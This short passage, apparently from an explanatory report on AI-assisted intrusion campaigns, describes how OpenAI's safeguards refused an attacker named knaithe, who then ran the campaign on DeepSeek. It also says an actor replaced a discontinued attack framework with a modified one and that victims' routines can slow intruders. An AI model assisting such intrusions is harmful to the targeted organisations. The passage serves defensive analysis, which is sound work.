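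According to UT Austin RSOC, knaithe had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but used neither for attacks. OpenAI said its safeguards had refused requests and that it eventually disabled a linked account. The campaign ran on DeepSeek instead. The refusals may have reduced the quality of the attacks more than their speed, if OpenAI's model would have got further than DeepSeek's.

Losing a framework may be no more serious. The security company ThreatBook acquired CyberStrikeAI in September 2026 and discontinued the open-source version in late November because intruders were abusing it. The actor behind the internet provider intrusion has replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX on the same servers. The actor switched within the month before Microsoft's report of 1 December, so possibly before ThreatBook's decision.

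The victim's routine can delay an intruder more than any of these measures. Suppose an intruder gets in on a Monday, and the only account that can open Tarnfield's drawings is one the backup system uses on Sunday nights. Agents might finish everything else in three hours and a person in 30, but neither could open the drawings before Sunday.
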